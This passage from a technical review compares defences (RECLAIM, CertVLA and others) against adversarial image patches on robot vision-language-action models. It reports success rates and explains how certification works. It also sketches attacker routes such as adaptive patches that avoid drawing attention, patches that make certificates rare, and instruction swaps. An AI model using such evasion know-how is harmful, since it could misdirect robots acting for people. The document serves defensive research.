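These tests don't cover patches that could make the model misperceive the target object while leaving the robot's features intact. Wang, Xu and Li acknowledge that their method can't stop such attacks, though they expect these patches to transfer less easily from one task to another. The method also relies on knowing where the camera is, so moving the camera would probably cause false alarms. It still detected attacks well under new lighting and backgrounds.

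### Editing out whatever attracts too much attention

RECLAIM, the defence from Zhu and colleagues, doesn't retrain the model either. It looks for image regions that attract persistent attention, giving less weight to those where the attention is due to the robot's own arm. It then tries up to nine edits on each suspicious region, such as greying it out, blurring it or filling it in from its surroundings. An edit qualifies if it reduces attention to the region and a different kind of edit has a similar effect on attention elsewhere. RECLAIM favours qualifying edits that reduce attention the most and make the model more certain of its next action.

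Under UADA patches, RECLAIM raised OpenVLA's success rate from 0% to 52.9%. It helped much less with another model, NORA, whose success rate rose from 37.1% to 40.1%.

On clean images, overall success fell only from 68.75% to 67.5%, but success on Long fell from 50% to 30%. That drop is four attempts out of 20, so alone it could be chance. But success on Long also fell by 25 points with both a plain grey patch and a scrambled one, over 60 attempts each. These patches did little harm by themselves, so the editing probably interferes with longer tasks.

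RECLAIM takes 549 milliseconds per step on average, about twice as long as the undefended model. Every 20 steps, it pauses for almost six seconds to run a full search for edits.

Zhu and colleagues used only patches generated beforehand, so they did not test adaptive attacks. An attacker who knew the method could try to create a patch that changes the action without attracting much attention.

### What CertVLA certifies

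Testing a defence against known attacks does not show that it will withstand new ones. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead proves a property that holds for any patch within a size limit, whatever its pattern and however the attacker made it.

The method covers parts of the image with masks. Their positions overlap so that at least one mask completely hides any patch that fits into a square of a chosen size. For each mask $i$, the model predicts a chunk of actions $A_i$. It then predicts another chunk $A_{ij}$ with a second mask $j$ added. The robot may carry out $A_i$ as a certified action only if

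$$\frac{d(A_{ij},A_i)}{Q_{ij}}\le\tau\quad\text{for every second mask } j.$$

Here $d$ measures the difference between two chunks, $Q_{ij}$ is the 95th percentile of that difference in undisturbed attempts, and $\tau$ is a tolerance. (A tiny constant added to $Q_{ij}$ prevents division by zero.)

This invented example uses three masks, a patch hidden by mask 2, and $\tau=1.2$. The cells show the left-hand side of the condition.

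| First mask | Add mask 1 | Add mask 2 | Add mask 3 | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.9 | 0.6 | No |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.9 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3.1 | 0 | No |

Masks 1 and 3 each leave the patch visible, so adding mask 2 to either changes the action a lot. Mask 2 hides the patch, so adding mask 1 or 3 changes the action little, and the robot carries out $A_2$.

The proof works because one of the second masks must hide the patch, so the prediction with that mask is the same as it would be without the patch. Any action that passes is therefore close to a prediction the patch couldn't influence. If every decision in an attempt passes, the whole attempt is certified.

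The certificate limits how far predictions can be from patch-free predictions, but it doesn't guarantee that the task succeeds. For that, Lu and colleagues also have to assume that any attempt whose actions all stay within this limit will succeed. That assumption could be false, for example if the masks hide the target object. The main results count certified successes but not certified failures, so they don't show how often the assumption is wrong.

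The table gives LIBERO success rates in percent, averaged over the four suites. "Certified" counts only successful attempts in which every decision passed. The texture attacks cover an object's surface with an adversarial pattern.

| Model | Patch: success | Patch: certified | Texture: success | Texture: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned on masked images | 94.0 | 82.5 | 70.3 | 56.3 |
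| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0 | 94.0 | 78.0 | 76.8 |
| π0 | 83.5 | 61.8 | 84.0 | 62.5 |
| π0.5 | 90.8 | 76.5 | 94.5 | 88.5 |

These certified rates aren't guaranteed minimums, because the check runs on the images the robot receives during an attack, and a different patch could make more decisions fail it. When a decision fails, the robot falls back on an uncertified action. The proof rules out misleading certificates, but it doesn't prevent an attacker from making certificates rare. Lu and colleagues tested existing attacks and did not try to optimise one to do this.

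The tolerance $\tau$ is set so that at least half of undisturbed attempts should pass. A larger $\tau$ would let more attempts pass but allow the actions to differ more from the patch-free predictions.

The main results don't show how much the defence reduces performance on clean images, and the defence requires many predictions. With 64 masks, a setting that Lu and colleagues tried, a certified decision takes at least 66 predictions: one from the full image, one with a single mask and 64 with a second mask added. In the worst case, it takes 4,161.

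On a physical robot, π0.5 succeeded in 9 of 10 trials without a patch and 4 of 10 with one. With the patch and CertVLA, it succeeded in 6 of 10, and three of those successes were certified. The two-trial improvement with CertVLA could easily be due to chance.

### The four defences side by side

| Defence | How it works | Guarantee | Clean success of OpenVLA, before and after (%) | Adaptive test |
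|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARF | Retrains the image encoder | None | 76.8, 76.5 | Yes, with its developers' own attack |
| Joint-sensor check | Hides image patches that conflict with the sensors | None | 68.0, 68.0 | Yes, two variants of one attack on one suite |
| RECLAIM | Edits regions that attract too much attention | None | 68.8, 67.5 | No |
| CertVLA | Compares actions predicted from masked images | Certified actions are close to a patch-free prediction | Not in the main results | No, but the proof covers any patch within the size limit |

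SARF, the joint-sensor check and RECLAIM were all tested against three older attacks (UADA, UPA and EDPA). OpenVLA's average success rate across these attacks was 73.3% with SARF, 62.6% with the joint-sensor check and 48.3% with RECLAIM. This ranking is only a rough guide because each group used its own patches and placements, and SARF started from a version of OpenVLA that succeeded more often without attacks.

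### The instruction remains unprotected

All four defences assume that the attacker changes only what the camera sees. The joint-sensor check would probably miss an altered instruction, because the arm would still appear where the sensors place it. CertVLA uses the same instruction with every mask. If an attacker replaced "soup" with "butter", all the predictions could agree on fetching the butter, and the robot would bring the wrong object even though its actions were certified.

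None of the four defences was tested with an optimised instruction, or with an attack on image and instruction together. Trinh and colleagues also left the instruction unchanged. LEAF's tests involved no robot, and VLA-Fool attacked an OpenVLA model that had no defence.

An attack that searches over image patches and instruction wordings together would need to target the complete defended system and use only wordings that still ask for the same task.
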